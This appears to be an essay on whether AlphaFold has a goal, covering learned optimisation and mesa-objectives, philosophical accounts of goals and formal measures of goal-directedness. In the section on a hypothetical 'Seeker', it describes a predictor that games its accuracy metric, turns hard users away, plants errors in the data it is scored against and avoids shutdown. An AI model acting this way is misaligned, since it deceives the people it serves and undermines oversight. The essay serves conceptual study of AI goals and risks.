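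Even if AlphaFold had a goal, we couldn't tell which one from its training data. On the proteins in the training set, a system would give much the same answers whether it aimed to find the real structure, the structure the archive would list, or the structure an earlier network would predict. A system that just turned sequences into structures, with no aim, could also give those answers. These possibilities differ only in what they imply for new cases.

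Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, finds the same problem in Agent-3, an imagined AI agent that he assumes has goals. He thinks its training could leave it with the goals in its written specification, the goals its developers intended, a distorted version of either, a desire for reward, or goals that were merely correlated with reward in training. The main argument for a desire for reward is that any other goal will sometimes conflict with scoring well, and training will then change the agent until it cares more about scoring well. But this argument works best for a system that knows it is in training and how its developers score it, and AlphaFold's input contains no information about training, scoring or AlphaFold itself.

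It can be hard to find out what a predictor has learned, even when its designers are trying to. Boge describes physicists who looked for unknown physics using autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They trained the networks on simulated images of ordinary particle jets, so that a badly reconstructed image would indicate something unusual. Early results were promising, but the method stopped working when Finke and colleagues swapped the ordinary and unusual images. The images that had served as unusual were more complex, and a network that had learned to reconstruct complex images could also reconstruct simple ones. Boge says it took time to realise what objective the machine was really following. "Objective" may be too strong, since a network can be good at reconstructing some images and bad at others without pursuing anything. But knowing the loss clearly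 hadn't let the physicists predict what the network would learn to do.

### A system that wanted accurate predictions

We can compare AlphaFold with an imagined system, Seeker, that really does want its predictions to have the lowest possible average error across all the proteins it receives. If 50 of its next 100 proteins are easy, with an error of 1 Å each, and 50 are hard, with an error of 5 Å each, the average is 3 Å. Seeker could try to predict the hard ones better. But if it could persuade 40 of the people with hard proteins to go elsewhere, the average would fall to (50 × 1 + 10 × 5) / 60, or about 1.7 Å, without any prediction improving.

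Seeker would also have an instrumental goal of influencing how people score it. Jumper and colleagues report that experimenters already use AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret their data. Seeker could therefore favour plausible mistakes that experimenters were likely to build into their structures, because a mistake that entered the archive would count as a correct answer. Similarly, Halberstadt imagines a version of GPT-3 that hacks the internet so that every article has the same text, which makes the next word easy to predict. Seeker's other instrumental goals would include getting more sequence data and computing power, and not being shut down while it could still improve its record.

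AlphaFold does none of this, but that alone proves little. It can output only coordinates and estimates of its own accuracy, so a Seeker in its position might have no way to act on what it wanted. How AlphaFold was trained is better evidence. It learned from a copy of the Protein Data Bank that its engineers downloaded on 28 August 2019, and later also from predictions by an earlier network. The training program sampled proteins by a fixed rule, under which those with many close relatives in the archive came up less often, and cut each chain to a random stretch of 256 amino acids. The network's predictions for one protein had no effect on which protein came next.

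In symbols, training tried to find weights *w* that made this sum small:

L(f(x₁; w), y₁) + L(f(x₂; w), y₂) + …

Here f(x₁; w) is the network's prediction for the first protein, and y₁ is the structure that the program compares it with. The weights affect the predictions, but not the proteins x₁, x₂, ... or the answers y₁, y₂, .... Each slope the program computes reflects only how a different prediction for a protein would have changed the loss on that protein. If a weight would have helped AlphaFold attract easier proteins, the slope would not reflect that. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action can lead to a better situation later, and training can reward the agent for that.

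The confidence score is a good test of whether AlphaFold's loss function is its goal. The confidence loss is low when the network correctly estimates how accurate its structure is. The network could apparently achieve this either by judging structures better or by scrambling every structure and always reporting an accuracy near zero, which would be correct. A system that cared only about the confidence loss would have reason to scramble the structures. But in Hayduk's version of the training code, the program treats the structure's measured accuracy as a fixed number when it computes the slope of the confidence loss. This loss can therefore push the network to improve its estimate, but it doesn't push the network to make the structure worse so that the estimate comes true.

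AlphaFold's predictions affected its training data once, when the engineers trained the final network partly on an initial network's more confident predictions. But the final network started from scratch, and the engineers did not adjust the initial network's weights according to how well the final network did. So training did not push the initial network towards predictions that would be useful or easy for a later network. A longer feedback loop is also possible, since experimenters who use AlphaFold may deposit structures that later versions train on. Old errors could then persist in new networks. That would be a problem, but it would happen because each network fitted its training examples, without any network needing to want it.

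Training does reward one kind of looking ahead, since an early step of the structure module can get credit for making a later one more accurate. But both steps are part of predicting the same protein, so this does not reward influencing anything outside the calculation. Halberstadt adds that hacking the world would not improve a model's predictions until the model did it very well. Training makes small changes to a network, each of which has to improve its predictions, so it would not reward a half-formed ability to interfere with the archive.

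None of this rules out a much narrower goal. A system could have the goal of getting only the current protein right, regardless of its accuracy on other proteins or its long-run average. It would have no reason to refuse hard requests, and its outward behavior would be the same as that of a predictor with no goal. Finding such a goal would require examining how the network computes its answer.

### Whether training produced an objective inside the network

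Even on the best argument that AlphaFold has a goal, the loss is not that goal. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argue that training can produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by some objective represented inside it. This learned objective, or mesa-objective, may differ from the loss. Halberstadt describes this as requiring an extra step, in which training on a loss turns the network into something that optimises. He thinks this is less likely than people assume, but possible.

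The 2018 version of AlphaFold had an objective when it ran, because it used a separate search procedure to minimise a potential. As the blogger Quinn points out, the objective that shaped the final structure was related to the loss that trained the network but not identical to it. People wrote that search procedure. AlphaFold 2 would have a learned objective if training had produced a similar procedure inside its network.

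Protein folding is one of the more likely places for this to happen. A protein generally settles into a shape with low free energy, so its structure could be predicted by computing the energy of every possible shape and choosing the lowest. Older programs such as Rosetta try to find that shape with a hand-designed energy function, but there are far too many shapes to check them all. Hayduk gives the classic estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids, each with three possible positions, has 3¹⁰⁰ arrangements. A network that had learned to score shapes and improve them would have a method that worked on new proteins, unlike a network that had only memorised answers.

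James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov hypothesize in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that AlphaFold 2 learned an approximate energy function. They suggest that the alignment of related proteins brings the prediction close to the right shape, and that the later layers then act as an "unrolled optimizer", with each layer corresponding to a step toward lower energy.

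They tested whether AlphaFold could judge structures without an alignment. For each protein, they gave it the amino acid sequence and a decoy, a candidate structure that might be good or bad, through the input normally used for the structure of a related protein. They removed most of the decoy's side-chain atoms and hid its sequence, because AlphaFold had been overconfident when that sequence closely matched the target's. They then multiplied two of AlphaFold's confidence scores by the similarity between the decoy and the structure AlphaFold produced, and counted the decoy as good if the product was high.

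On 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each, AlphaFold's ranking had an average correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' true quality, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. DeepAccNet, a network built for judging structures, scored 0.831, and Rosetta's energy function scored 0.760. AlphaFold was much worse at finding good structures without help. When it was given neither an alignment nor a decoy, its predictions had an average similarity to the true structures of 0.408 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.933 for the best-ranked decoys.

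The experiment is good evidence that AlphaFold learned to recognise plausible combinations of sequence and structure, but weaker evidence that it learned an energy function in the ordinary sense. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" to mean a function that has its optimum near the real structure and generally tracks how likely a sequence is to take a given shape. They do not mean literal free energy. Any model that can judge structures well would meet most of that definition, and the engineers had explicitly trained AlphaFold to judge its own accuracy. The researchers also calculated part of the score outside the network, by comparing the decoy with AlphaFold's output.

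The experiment also doesn't show that AlphaFold searches for low-energy structures. A learned objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense needs both a criterion and a search that uses it. A system can have the criterion without the search, just as a spelling checker can recognise a correctly spelled word without being able to write a sentence. Roney and Ovchinnikov present the idea that AlphaFold moves step by step towards lower energy as a hypothesis. Jumper and colleagues similarly hypothesise that the network needs the alignment mainly to find the rough shape early on. Their snapshots of gradual improvement are consistent with a search, but the same improvement could happen without one. In the structure module, the engineers trained for gradual improvement directly by scoring the backbone after each step.

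Another of Roney and Ovchinnikov's experiments is evidence against AlphaFold searching thoroughly. They connected two copies of AlphaFold, so that the first generated structures and the second scored them, and used gradient ascent to change the first copy's input to raise the second copy's confidence score. Without alignments, this produced substantially better structures than a normal AlphaFold run for 50 of 123 proteins. So AlphaFold's confidence score could guide an outside search to better structures than AlphaFold had found. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggest that their procedure searches more widely than the network does. If AlphaFold does search, it probably searches locally, making small improvements to whatever shape it starts from.

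Later evidence also gives the hypothesis only partial support. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins sheds light on AlphaFold's black box* (2025) tested whether AlphaFold could predict which flexible proteins bind to a protein called LC8. It was highly successful, and its scores correlated with how strongly the proteins bound in experiments. The researchers take this as evidence for a learned energy function, but they think it is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its low points. They also warn that the correlation can disappear in mixed datasets, because different groups of proteins follow different trends. If AlphaFold had learned a single accurate energy function, its scores would probably be easier to compare across groups. The tests with altered binding pockets are also consistent with a less accurate function, since newer systems often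 left a molecule in a pocket that no longer suited it.

Boge points out that AlphaFold 2's loss rewards correct geometry and the recovery of evolutionary information, but no part of it requires the network to learn how proteins fold. If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right, the network learned some of this anyway because it was useful for prediction. That would mean the network learned more than its loss explicitly required, but it would take more evidence to show that it also has a goal.

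### Descending an energy and rolling downhill

Suppose the later layers really do move each structure towards lower learned energy. Each step would then look roughly like this:

new positions = old positions − (step size × slope of the energy)

This is the same rule as in the toy training example, but it changes atoms' positions instead of a weight. A ball rolling slowly down a rough hillside follows much the same rule, with height in place of energy. Nobody thinks the ball wants to reach the valley, because the slope beneath it at each moment is enough to explain its path.

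On the present evidence, AlphaFold is more like a ball rolling downhill than a hiker who wants to reach the valley. The ball stops in the first hollow, while the hiker will climb a ridge if there is lower ground beyond it and look for another path if a landslide blocks hers. Without a sequence alignment, AlphaFold settles on a poor structure, even though it would often give a better one a higher score if someone supplied it. The alignment seems to work by starting AlphaFold's search near a good structure.

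Nobody shaped the hillside to bring balls to a particular place, but if AlphaFold has an energy landscape, training shaped it so that its low points would lie near real structures. A marble run is a closer comparison, since its builder arranges the track so that the marble ends up in a cup. The track's design explains why the marble reliably gets there, but it doesn't give the marble a goal.

A defender of learned objectives could reply that the marble run is too simple. The 2018 AlphaFold also moved downhill on a score, and it seems fair to call that optimisation. If researchers found the same procedure inside AlphaFold 2's network, it would be arbitrary not to call it optimisation just because training had put it there. To test for it, they could look for a quantity inside the network that behaves like an energy, alter it, and check whether the structure moves to the new low point. Roney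 and Ovchinnikov only changed the network's inputs and measured its outputs, so their results can't settle whether the network contains such a procedure.

A positive result would mean that AlphaFold has a learned objective in the technical sense, but a very limited one. The objective would be to lower the energy of a set of coordinates in a computer's memory for a given sequence, and the process would end when the last layer had run. It would give AlphaFold no reason to seek easier proteins, gather data or keep running. It would also differ from the training loss, because the learned energy measures how well a structure fits its sequence, while FAPE measures how far the structure is from the target structure, which AlphaFold isn't given as input.

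## Does AlphaFold have a goal on the main philosophical accounts of goals?

Even if researchers found a learned objective inside AlphaFold, it would be debatable whether that objective was a goal, because philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what having a goal involves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says the question of when we are entitled to attribute goals has become more pressing for agents built on language models. Older accounts are based on behaviour, such as whether a system corrects its course, or whether an observer can predict it by assuming that it wants something. Others are based on the history that shaped the system. AlphaFold passes some of the looser tests, as do cameras and pocket calculators, but on most accounts it has no goal.

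### Feedback and persistence

A torpedo that homes in on a ship seems to have a goal in a way that a bullet does not, because if the ship turns, the torpedo turns after it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, built a general account of purpose on cases like this. They wanted it to apply equally to animals and machines, so they looked only at how an object's output relates to its input, not at its internal structure. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a "final condition", in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. The torpedo's final condition is hitting the ship. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's behaviour has no final condition because its hands just keep going round.

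Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they use the idea of negative feedback to be more precise. A torpedo steers at each moment according to how far off course it is, and the correction reduces the error. AlphaFold has no such feedback. Its final condition would presumably be a set of coordinates that matches the real protein, but it receives no signal about the mismatch while it runs. Recycling feeds the last predicted structure back into the network without any measure of its error.

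They also count a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, apparently because the snake saw the frog beforehand, even though the strike is over too quickly for the snake to see whether it is on course. AlphaFold could perhaps qualify in the same way, since the alignment carries traces of the protein's shape and could be called a signal from the target that arrives before the calculation starts. But by that standard a camera has a purpose too, because light from a scene reaches it and produces a picture that corresponds to the scene. A snake that misses can also strike again, whereas AlphaFold gets no signal that its prediction was wrong.

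This account treats prediction as a way of pursuing something. For example, a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. AlphaFold also makes predictions, but any pursuit they serve is that of the biologist who uses them.

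Armstrong's informal test depends only on results, not on feedback. He counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches much the same result from very different starting points. An agent that makes ice cream whatever its situation presumably has ice cream among its goals. He calls the general question very tricky and offers this only as a working definition.

It is unclear what counts as the outcome for AlphaFold. If the starting positions are sequences and the outcomes are structures, AlphaFold fails the test, since very different sequences usually lead to different structures. If the outcome is instead "an accurate structure", AlphaFold reaches it from a great many natural sequences, but then a pocket calculator also has a goal, since it reaches "the right answer" from any sum. The outcome could also be the structure of one particular protein. AlphaFold 3 starts each run from a random cloud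 of atoms, and for a protein it predicts well, different clouds should lead to nearly the same structure. This fits Armstrong's wording, but so does a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the side.

The test works better if the starting positions include obstacles. If a faulty script overwrites half the coordinates before the biologist opens the file, AlphaFold does nothing, because it has finished running. A cook who dropped the ice cream would make some more. If the search programs find only five related sequences, a person who wanted the structure might try another database or ask a colleague for unpublished data. AlphaFold runs the same calculation and will probably return a worse structure. It can recover from some disturbances within a run, since a later pass may correct part of the chain that an earlier one misplaced, but this is a limited kind of persistence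 that relies entirely on evidence AlphaFold already has.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) sets a similar standard for agency. It attributes agency more readily to systems that adapt robustly across many environments to achieve coherent goals, and notes that a system trained to play chess or Go may adapt only within its game. AlphaFold adapts even less. It predicts different structures for different proteins, but it doesn't change its approach when something gets in the way.

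### The intentional stance

Another way to decide whether a system has a goal is to ask whether assuming one helps us predict what it will do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for prediction. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett thinks that a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a lot of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them.

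Dennett's best example among machines is a chess computer. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. An opponent who assumes that the computer wants to win can therefore rule out most of its moves without knowing how the program works. Dennett contrasts this with the lectern in his lecture room. We could predict that the lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

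AlphaFold is a better candidate than the lectern. A biologist who has just solved a new structure by experiment, and who knows nothing about neural networks, can often predict AlphaFold's output to within an ångström or two by assuming that it wants to give the right answer and has enough evidence to find it. She could do this for thousands of proteins. But she could do just as well by assuming that AlphaFold works as designed, since its designers built it to produce accurate structures. Either way, she predicts that the output will match the real structure, and assuming a desire for accuracy adds nothing.

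The chess computer's designers also built it to win, but to predict its moves from that fact, an opponent has to reason from the end to the means by working out which moves would lead to a win. AlphaFold's supposed end is an accurate structure, and producing one is all it does. The intentional stance might therefore justify talking as if AlphaFold had beliefs about proteins, but it gives us much less reason to talk about what AlphaFold wants.

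In some cases, the design stance predicts behaviour better than the intentional stance. In the tests with altered binding pockets, systems similar to AlphaFold often left a molecule where it no longer fitted. An agent that wanted accuracy and understood the chemistry would have moved it. Someone who knew that these systems had learned from examples of bound molecules could have expected the mistake. Saying that the systems really want to match their training data would save the intentional stance, but only by choosing a desire to fit behaviour that we could already explain, as with the lectern.

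Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the condition that attributing a goal should unite behaviours that no single mechanism covers. Saying that an animal wants food does this, because the animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those behaviours. A thermostat has one mechanism that explains everything it does, so saying what it wants doesn't group its behaviours in any new way. AlphaFold uses several kinds of evidence, including the alignment and sometimes the structure of a related protein, but the same network processes them all. An account of how that network turns evidence into structures would cover exactly the same behaviour as an account of what AlphaFold wants.

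Dennett himself is more generous. He half-jokingly allows a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, though he doubts that they are really about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank. He thinks such descriptions become more justified as a system can learn about its surroundings in more ways and do more things. AlphaFold's internal tables are so specific to proteins that it is hard to imagine them being about anything else, so in that respect it is far ahead of the thermostat. But a goal would make a difference to what a system does with such information, and AlphaFold can do very little with it.

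A common complaint about Dennett's account is that it makes goals depend on the observer. A contributor to the forum discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* thinks this is the point of the account, and that nothing really is or is not an agent. Dennett disagrees. He says we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, still expects many people to find the account too dependent on interpretation, and treats the usefulness of the stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), part of an attempt to formalise Dennett's idea mathematically, adds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. These disputes matter less for AlphaFold than for more complicated systems, because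 assuming that AlphaFold has a goal is not very useful.

### Functions and goals

Even if AlphaFold has no goal, we can say that it gets some structures wrong, whereas nobody says that a glacier makes mistakes. One explanation is that AlphaFold has a function. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes the selected-effects theory, a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology. On this view, the function of an organism's part is whatever natural selection preserved it for doing. Hearts persisted because they pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function, and a heart that pumps badly is failing at it. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function, because the noise didn't help our ancestors survive.

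Butlin, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, extends this idea to learning from feedback. Training a neural network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't. AlphaFold's network would then have the function of turning sequences into structures like those in the archive, and would fail at it when it misplaced part of a protein.

Some things persist because of their effects without having a function. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to fix it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Butlin thinks learning is different because, like natural selection, it can build up complex adaptations and make a system's results more reliable. This seems right for AlphaFold, though its exact function is harder to identify. Training preserved weights that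 produced archive structures, and most archive structures closely match real proteins. The training history therefore doesn't clearly settle whether the network's function is to predict the structures in the archive or those in nature.

Butlin argues that having a function is not enough for having a goal. If someone has a deep cut, their heart keeps pumping blood out through the wound. The heart is doing what evolution selected it to do, but only the person, who wants to stay alive, will press a cloth against the cut. If every function were a goal, the orthogonality thesis would have to cover hearts and kidneys. Butlin attributes functions to features that selection or learning has preserved, and goals to whole systems that interact with their environments over time. AlphaFold clearly has features with functions, and Butlin's account is about what else a system needs to have a goal.

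### Dretske's conditions and AlexNet

Butlin starts with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought. According to Dretske, a system's output is an action if:

1. some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment;
2. the system learns to produce that output when it is in that state; and
3. it learns this partly because of the correlation.

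For example, a bird may try pecking at red pellets and find that they taste good. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. Dretske would say that the state now amounts to a belief that there are red pellets, and that this belief causes the pecking. The learning requirement excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer without any learning.

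Butlin objects that the theory would count AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as an agent. AlexNet assigns each image a probability of belonging to each of 1,000 categories. After some training, a pattern of activity inside it might correlate with pictures of pandas. Further training strengthens the connection between that pattern and the answer "panda" because the pattern tends to occur when that answer is correct. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but Butlin thinks it has only the function of classifying images and does not pursue a goal.

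AlphaFold would meet the conditions too. If some pattern in its table of pairs is correlated with two amino acids touching, training will connect that pattern to structures in which they are close together. Dretske's theory would therefore count AlphaFold as an agent that acts on beliefs about proteins. Butlin's objection depends on the intuition that an image classifier is not an agent, which anyone who thinks AlphaFold has a goal may not share. He argues in more detail by comparing AlexNet with a system that learned to play video games.

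### Learning what an output leads to

Butlin's "instrumental view" adds a condition about how the system learned. An entity is an agent if and only if:

1. it has come to give particular outputs for particular inputs, through a process that involves learning; and
2. this process is sensitive to instrumental value.

The second condition means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, whose function is to bring about a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. Butlin also intends this as an account of goals, so every agent has goals and nothing else does.

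DQN, which reached human-level performance on Atari games, meets both conditions. It receives the pixels on the screen and the game score, and it estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action it could take. When it takes an action, its learning rule adjusts the estimate for that action in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received. Q(s, a) is its estimate for the action it took, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the situation it has reached. The discount γ makes later rewards count less.

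In a simple game, the player can pick up a coin for 1 point, which ends the game, or go through a door for no points. Behind the door is a chest, and opening it earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment is half the error. The first time the system opens the chest, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the chest goes up to 5. The next time it goes through the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for the door goes up to 2.25, which is more than the coin is worth. The system will now prefer the door, although going through it earns nothing, because it can then open the chest.

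AlphaFold never learned anything this way, because its predictions had no effect on which protein came next. Butlin doesn't discuss AlphaFold, but he gives the same reason for saying that AlexNet is not an agent.

One complication is that AlphaFold produces its structures in stages, and training can reward an early stage for making a later one more accurate. Butlin discusses translation programs that use beam search, which compare several possible sentences before choosing one. He says this is not enough for agency because the program's output is the whole sentence, and the program does not choose it for its effect on later inputs. Likewise, AlphaFold's output is the finished structure, and the stages are only part of producing it.

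AlphaFold's weights are fixed when biologists use it, but this also makes no difference to whether it has a goal. Engineers sometimes freeze a game-playing system after training too. Butlin prefers to say that an output is an action if the right kind of process led to it, though he considers the view that a frozen system stops being an agent because it can no longer learn. On the view he prefers, a frozen DQN is still an agent, because it chooses the door as a result of having learned where the door leads. AlphaFold lacks a goal because it learned in a different way.

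In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that a system that searches ahead using a model of its environment may reasonably count as acting for reasons, which is more than he requires for minimal agency.

### Goals without intermediate steps

The instrumental view may be too strict about very simple goals. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses between levers that give different average rewards, and it has to learn which lever is best. Butlin says that such systems are not generally agents, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation they face next. But a system that tries every lever and settles on the best one seems to have a goal, even if it never has to do one thing in order to do another.

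The forum post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* agrees with Butlin that intermediate steps make agents seem like agents. It says that for simulators, language models that predict text, "the action is the goal". On this view, a predictor could have a goal with no intermediate steps, such as getting the current protein right, but Butlin's account rules this out.

I think the bandit example is a reasonable objection to Butlin, but it only helps AlphaFold a little.

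The bandit system learns by trying different outputs and adjusting to their results, so there is at least something that could be its goal. AlphaFold's training supplied the right answer each time, so the network never had to learn what effects its outputs would have.

### Identical systems with different histories

Because Butlin's account depends on history, two systems can behave identically although only one of them is an agent. Engineers could record which button DQN presses for every screen, then train a second network by supervised learning to press the same buttons. A perfect copy would go through the same doors and open the same chests. Butlin says that the copy is not an agent. Going through a door was in the copy's training data because it was valuable, but the copy's own learning was not sensitive to where doors lead.

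Butlin accepts that "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would likewise not immediately be an agent, because it has not learned anything. He argues that defining actions instead by what happens at the moment of choice, such as whether the system reasons about what to do, would make it hard to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

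This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because reasoning is not the only present-day difference between DQN and AlexNet. The outputs of DQN and its copy change their next inputs and tend to lead to a high score from many positions, while AlexNet's outputs do neither. Armstrong's test therefore groups the copy with DQN, which seems more natural than Butlin's grouping.

Butlin's account faces a similar problem with AlphaFold. Suppose a company trains a network by rewarding it whenever biologists come back with more proteins. Accurate predictions bring them back, so the network learns to predict accurately, and by coincidence it ends up with the same weights as AlphaFold. Butlin's account implies that this network has a goal and AlphaFold does not, although both would return the same structure for any given sequence. It is hard to see why this difference would matter for the orthogonality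 thesis, which is about what intelligent systems might pursue.

The objection is more of a problem for Butlin's account than for his conclusion about predictors. The copy of DQN seems like an agent because it reproduces behaviour that DQN learned because of its effects. AlphaFold's training data contained no such behaviour. Experimenters put a structure in the archive because they had found it, not because of anything it would lead to in a later round of prediction.

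### Supervised learning inside game-playing agents

Rothschild's unpublished draft *The New Associationism* (2026) makes the contrast between AlphaFold and DQN look less sharp. He argues that supervised learning is at the core of many AI systems that do not appear to use it, including game-playing ones. A chess system may get feedback only at the end of a long game, when it has won or lost. Temporal difference learning, the family of methods that includes DQN's, turns this into a series of prediction problems. The system learns to predict how promising each position is. Later experience supplies the answers, and training reduces the error in the predictions, much as it does for AlphaFold.

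If Rothschild is right, many reinforcement learning systems contain supervised learning, which is a problem for anyone who decides whether a system is an agent only by the kind of learning its engineers used. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), for example, describes reinforcement learning as a meaningful step towards agency beyond supervised learning.

Butlin's distinction can survive this, because what matters to him is whether a system's outputs affect what it learns from. In the game with the chest, the system went through the door and learned from the answer 0.9 × 5, which depended on what was behind the door. If it had picked up the coin, it would have learned about the coin instead. AlphaFold learns from the same target structure whatever it predicts. Rothschild himself says that a system can have a supervised learning component without the whole system being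 a case of supervised learning. DQN also has a rule that picks the action with the highest estimate, and that action changes what happens next.

Butlin has somewhat changed his view of other predictors. In 2022, he said that basic language models were not agents because their outputs during training did not affect their later inputs. By 2024, according to the university course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he considered them a borderline case whose status depends on how systematically they can learn from the text they are given. His newer criterion, according to the slides, still excludes systems that only learn to match inputs to outputs, such as image classifiers. It would presumably exclude AlphaFold too, since nothing AlphaFold does for one protein affects how it handles the next.

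The table gives the verdict on AlphaFold for each account, with Dretske's theory listed separately from Butlin's.

| Account | What it requires | Verdict on AlphaFold | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | The remaining error controls the system's behaviour | No goal | Looser versions that allow a snake's strike also allow a camera |
| Similar outcomes from different starts | The system reaches much the same result whatever the circumstances | No goal if the circumstances include obstacles | The answer depends on how we describe the outcome |
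| Intentional stance | Assuming beliefs and desires makes the system easier to predict | Perhaps beliefs, but little reason to assume a desire | Goals may seem to depend on the observer |
| Selection history | Selection or learning preserved a feature for its effects | A function, but not a goal | It is unclear whether the function is to match the archive or nature |
| Dretske's theory | The system learned to respond to an internal state because of what that state is correlated with | An agent | AlexNet is an agent too |
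| Butlin's instrumental view | The system's learning was sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs | No goal | Two identical systems can differ in whether they have a goal |

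## What do formal measures of goal-directedness say about a predictor?

Some AI researchers have tried to turn accounts like Dennett's into definitions precise enough to calculate with. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) scores a system by how much assuming it has a certain goal helps us predict its behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A perfect predictor gets the highest possible score on the first measure, but it isn't an agent under the second definition unless we count its training as part of the system.

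### Causal influence diagrams

Both proposals build on causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what when an agent makes a choice. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes three kinds of node. A decision node, shown as a square, is something the agent chooses. A utility node, shown as a diamond, is a number the agent tries to make large. Chance nodes, shown as circles, cover everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node shows a causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The agent's policy gives the probability of each choice, given what the agent knows.

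*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives the example of a website that chooses between political and apolitical posts. This choice is the decision node. The posts affect the user's opinions, which are a chance node, and both the posts and the opinions affect how often the user clicks, which is the utility node.

Anyone who draws this diagram has already assumed that the website is an agent and that it wants clicks. The same arrows drawn with only circles would make an ordinary causal graph. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) compares the plain graph to Dennett's physical stance and the influence diagram to his intentional stance. MacDermott, Kenton and their colleagues ask when the squares and diamonds are justified.

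### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time.

To calculate MEG, we first need a model of how a mouse that wanted cheese would behave. It might be good or bad at getting cheese, so the model has to cover every level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that is as random as possible while still getting that much cheese on average, so that the model assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal. For a single decision, the policy gives each option *d* this probability:

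P(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / [sum of exp(β × U) over all the options]

U(d) is the expected utility of the option, and β stands for competence. If β is 0, the model mouse moves at random. As β grows, it chooses the best option more and more reliably. MEG uses whichever β best predicts what the real mouse does, and compares that prediction with a random guess among the *n* options:

MEG = maximum over β of the average of [log P(d) − log(1/n)]

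The average is over the system's real behaviour, and if the system makes several decisions, these terms are added together. For the 80% mouse, the best model also gives an 80% probability of going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

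MacDermott and colleagues prove that random behaviour scores zero on their measure, and that a system gets the maximum score if its policy is the only optimal one. They also prove that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As the agent's moves became more random, its MEG for the real reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero. A second test kept the agent's play optimal but made the task easier by adding goal squares. MEG fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. The fall occurred because more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent has a goal. When the paper instead measured MEG for whatever utility function best explained the agent's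 moves, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be aiming for those in particular.

### A predictor that names helices and sheets

Neither paper discusses protein prediction, but we can invent a simple case. Suppose every protein is either a helix or a sheet, with equal probability, and a perfect predictor reads each sequence and names the type. (Real proteins often contain both.) The predictor's MEG depends on which utility we try:

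| Utility | Can the answer affect it? | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | Yes | 0.69 |
| The protein is a helix | No | 0 |
| The answer is "helix" | Yes | 0 |
| The answer is wrong | Yes | 0.69 |

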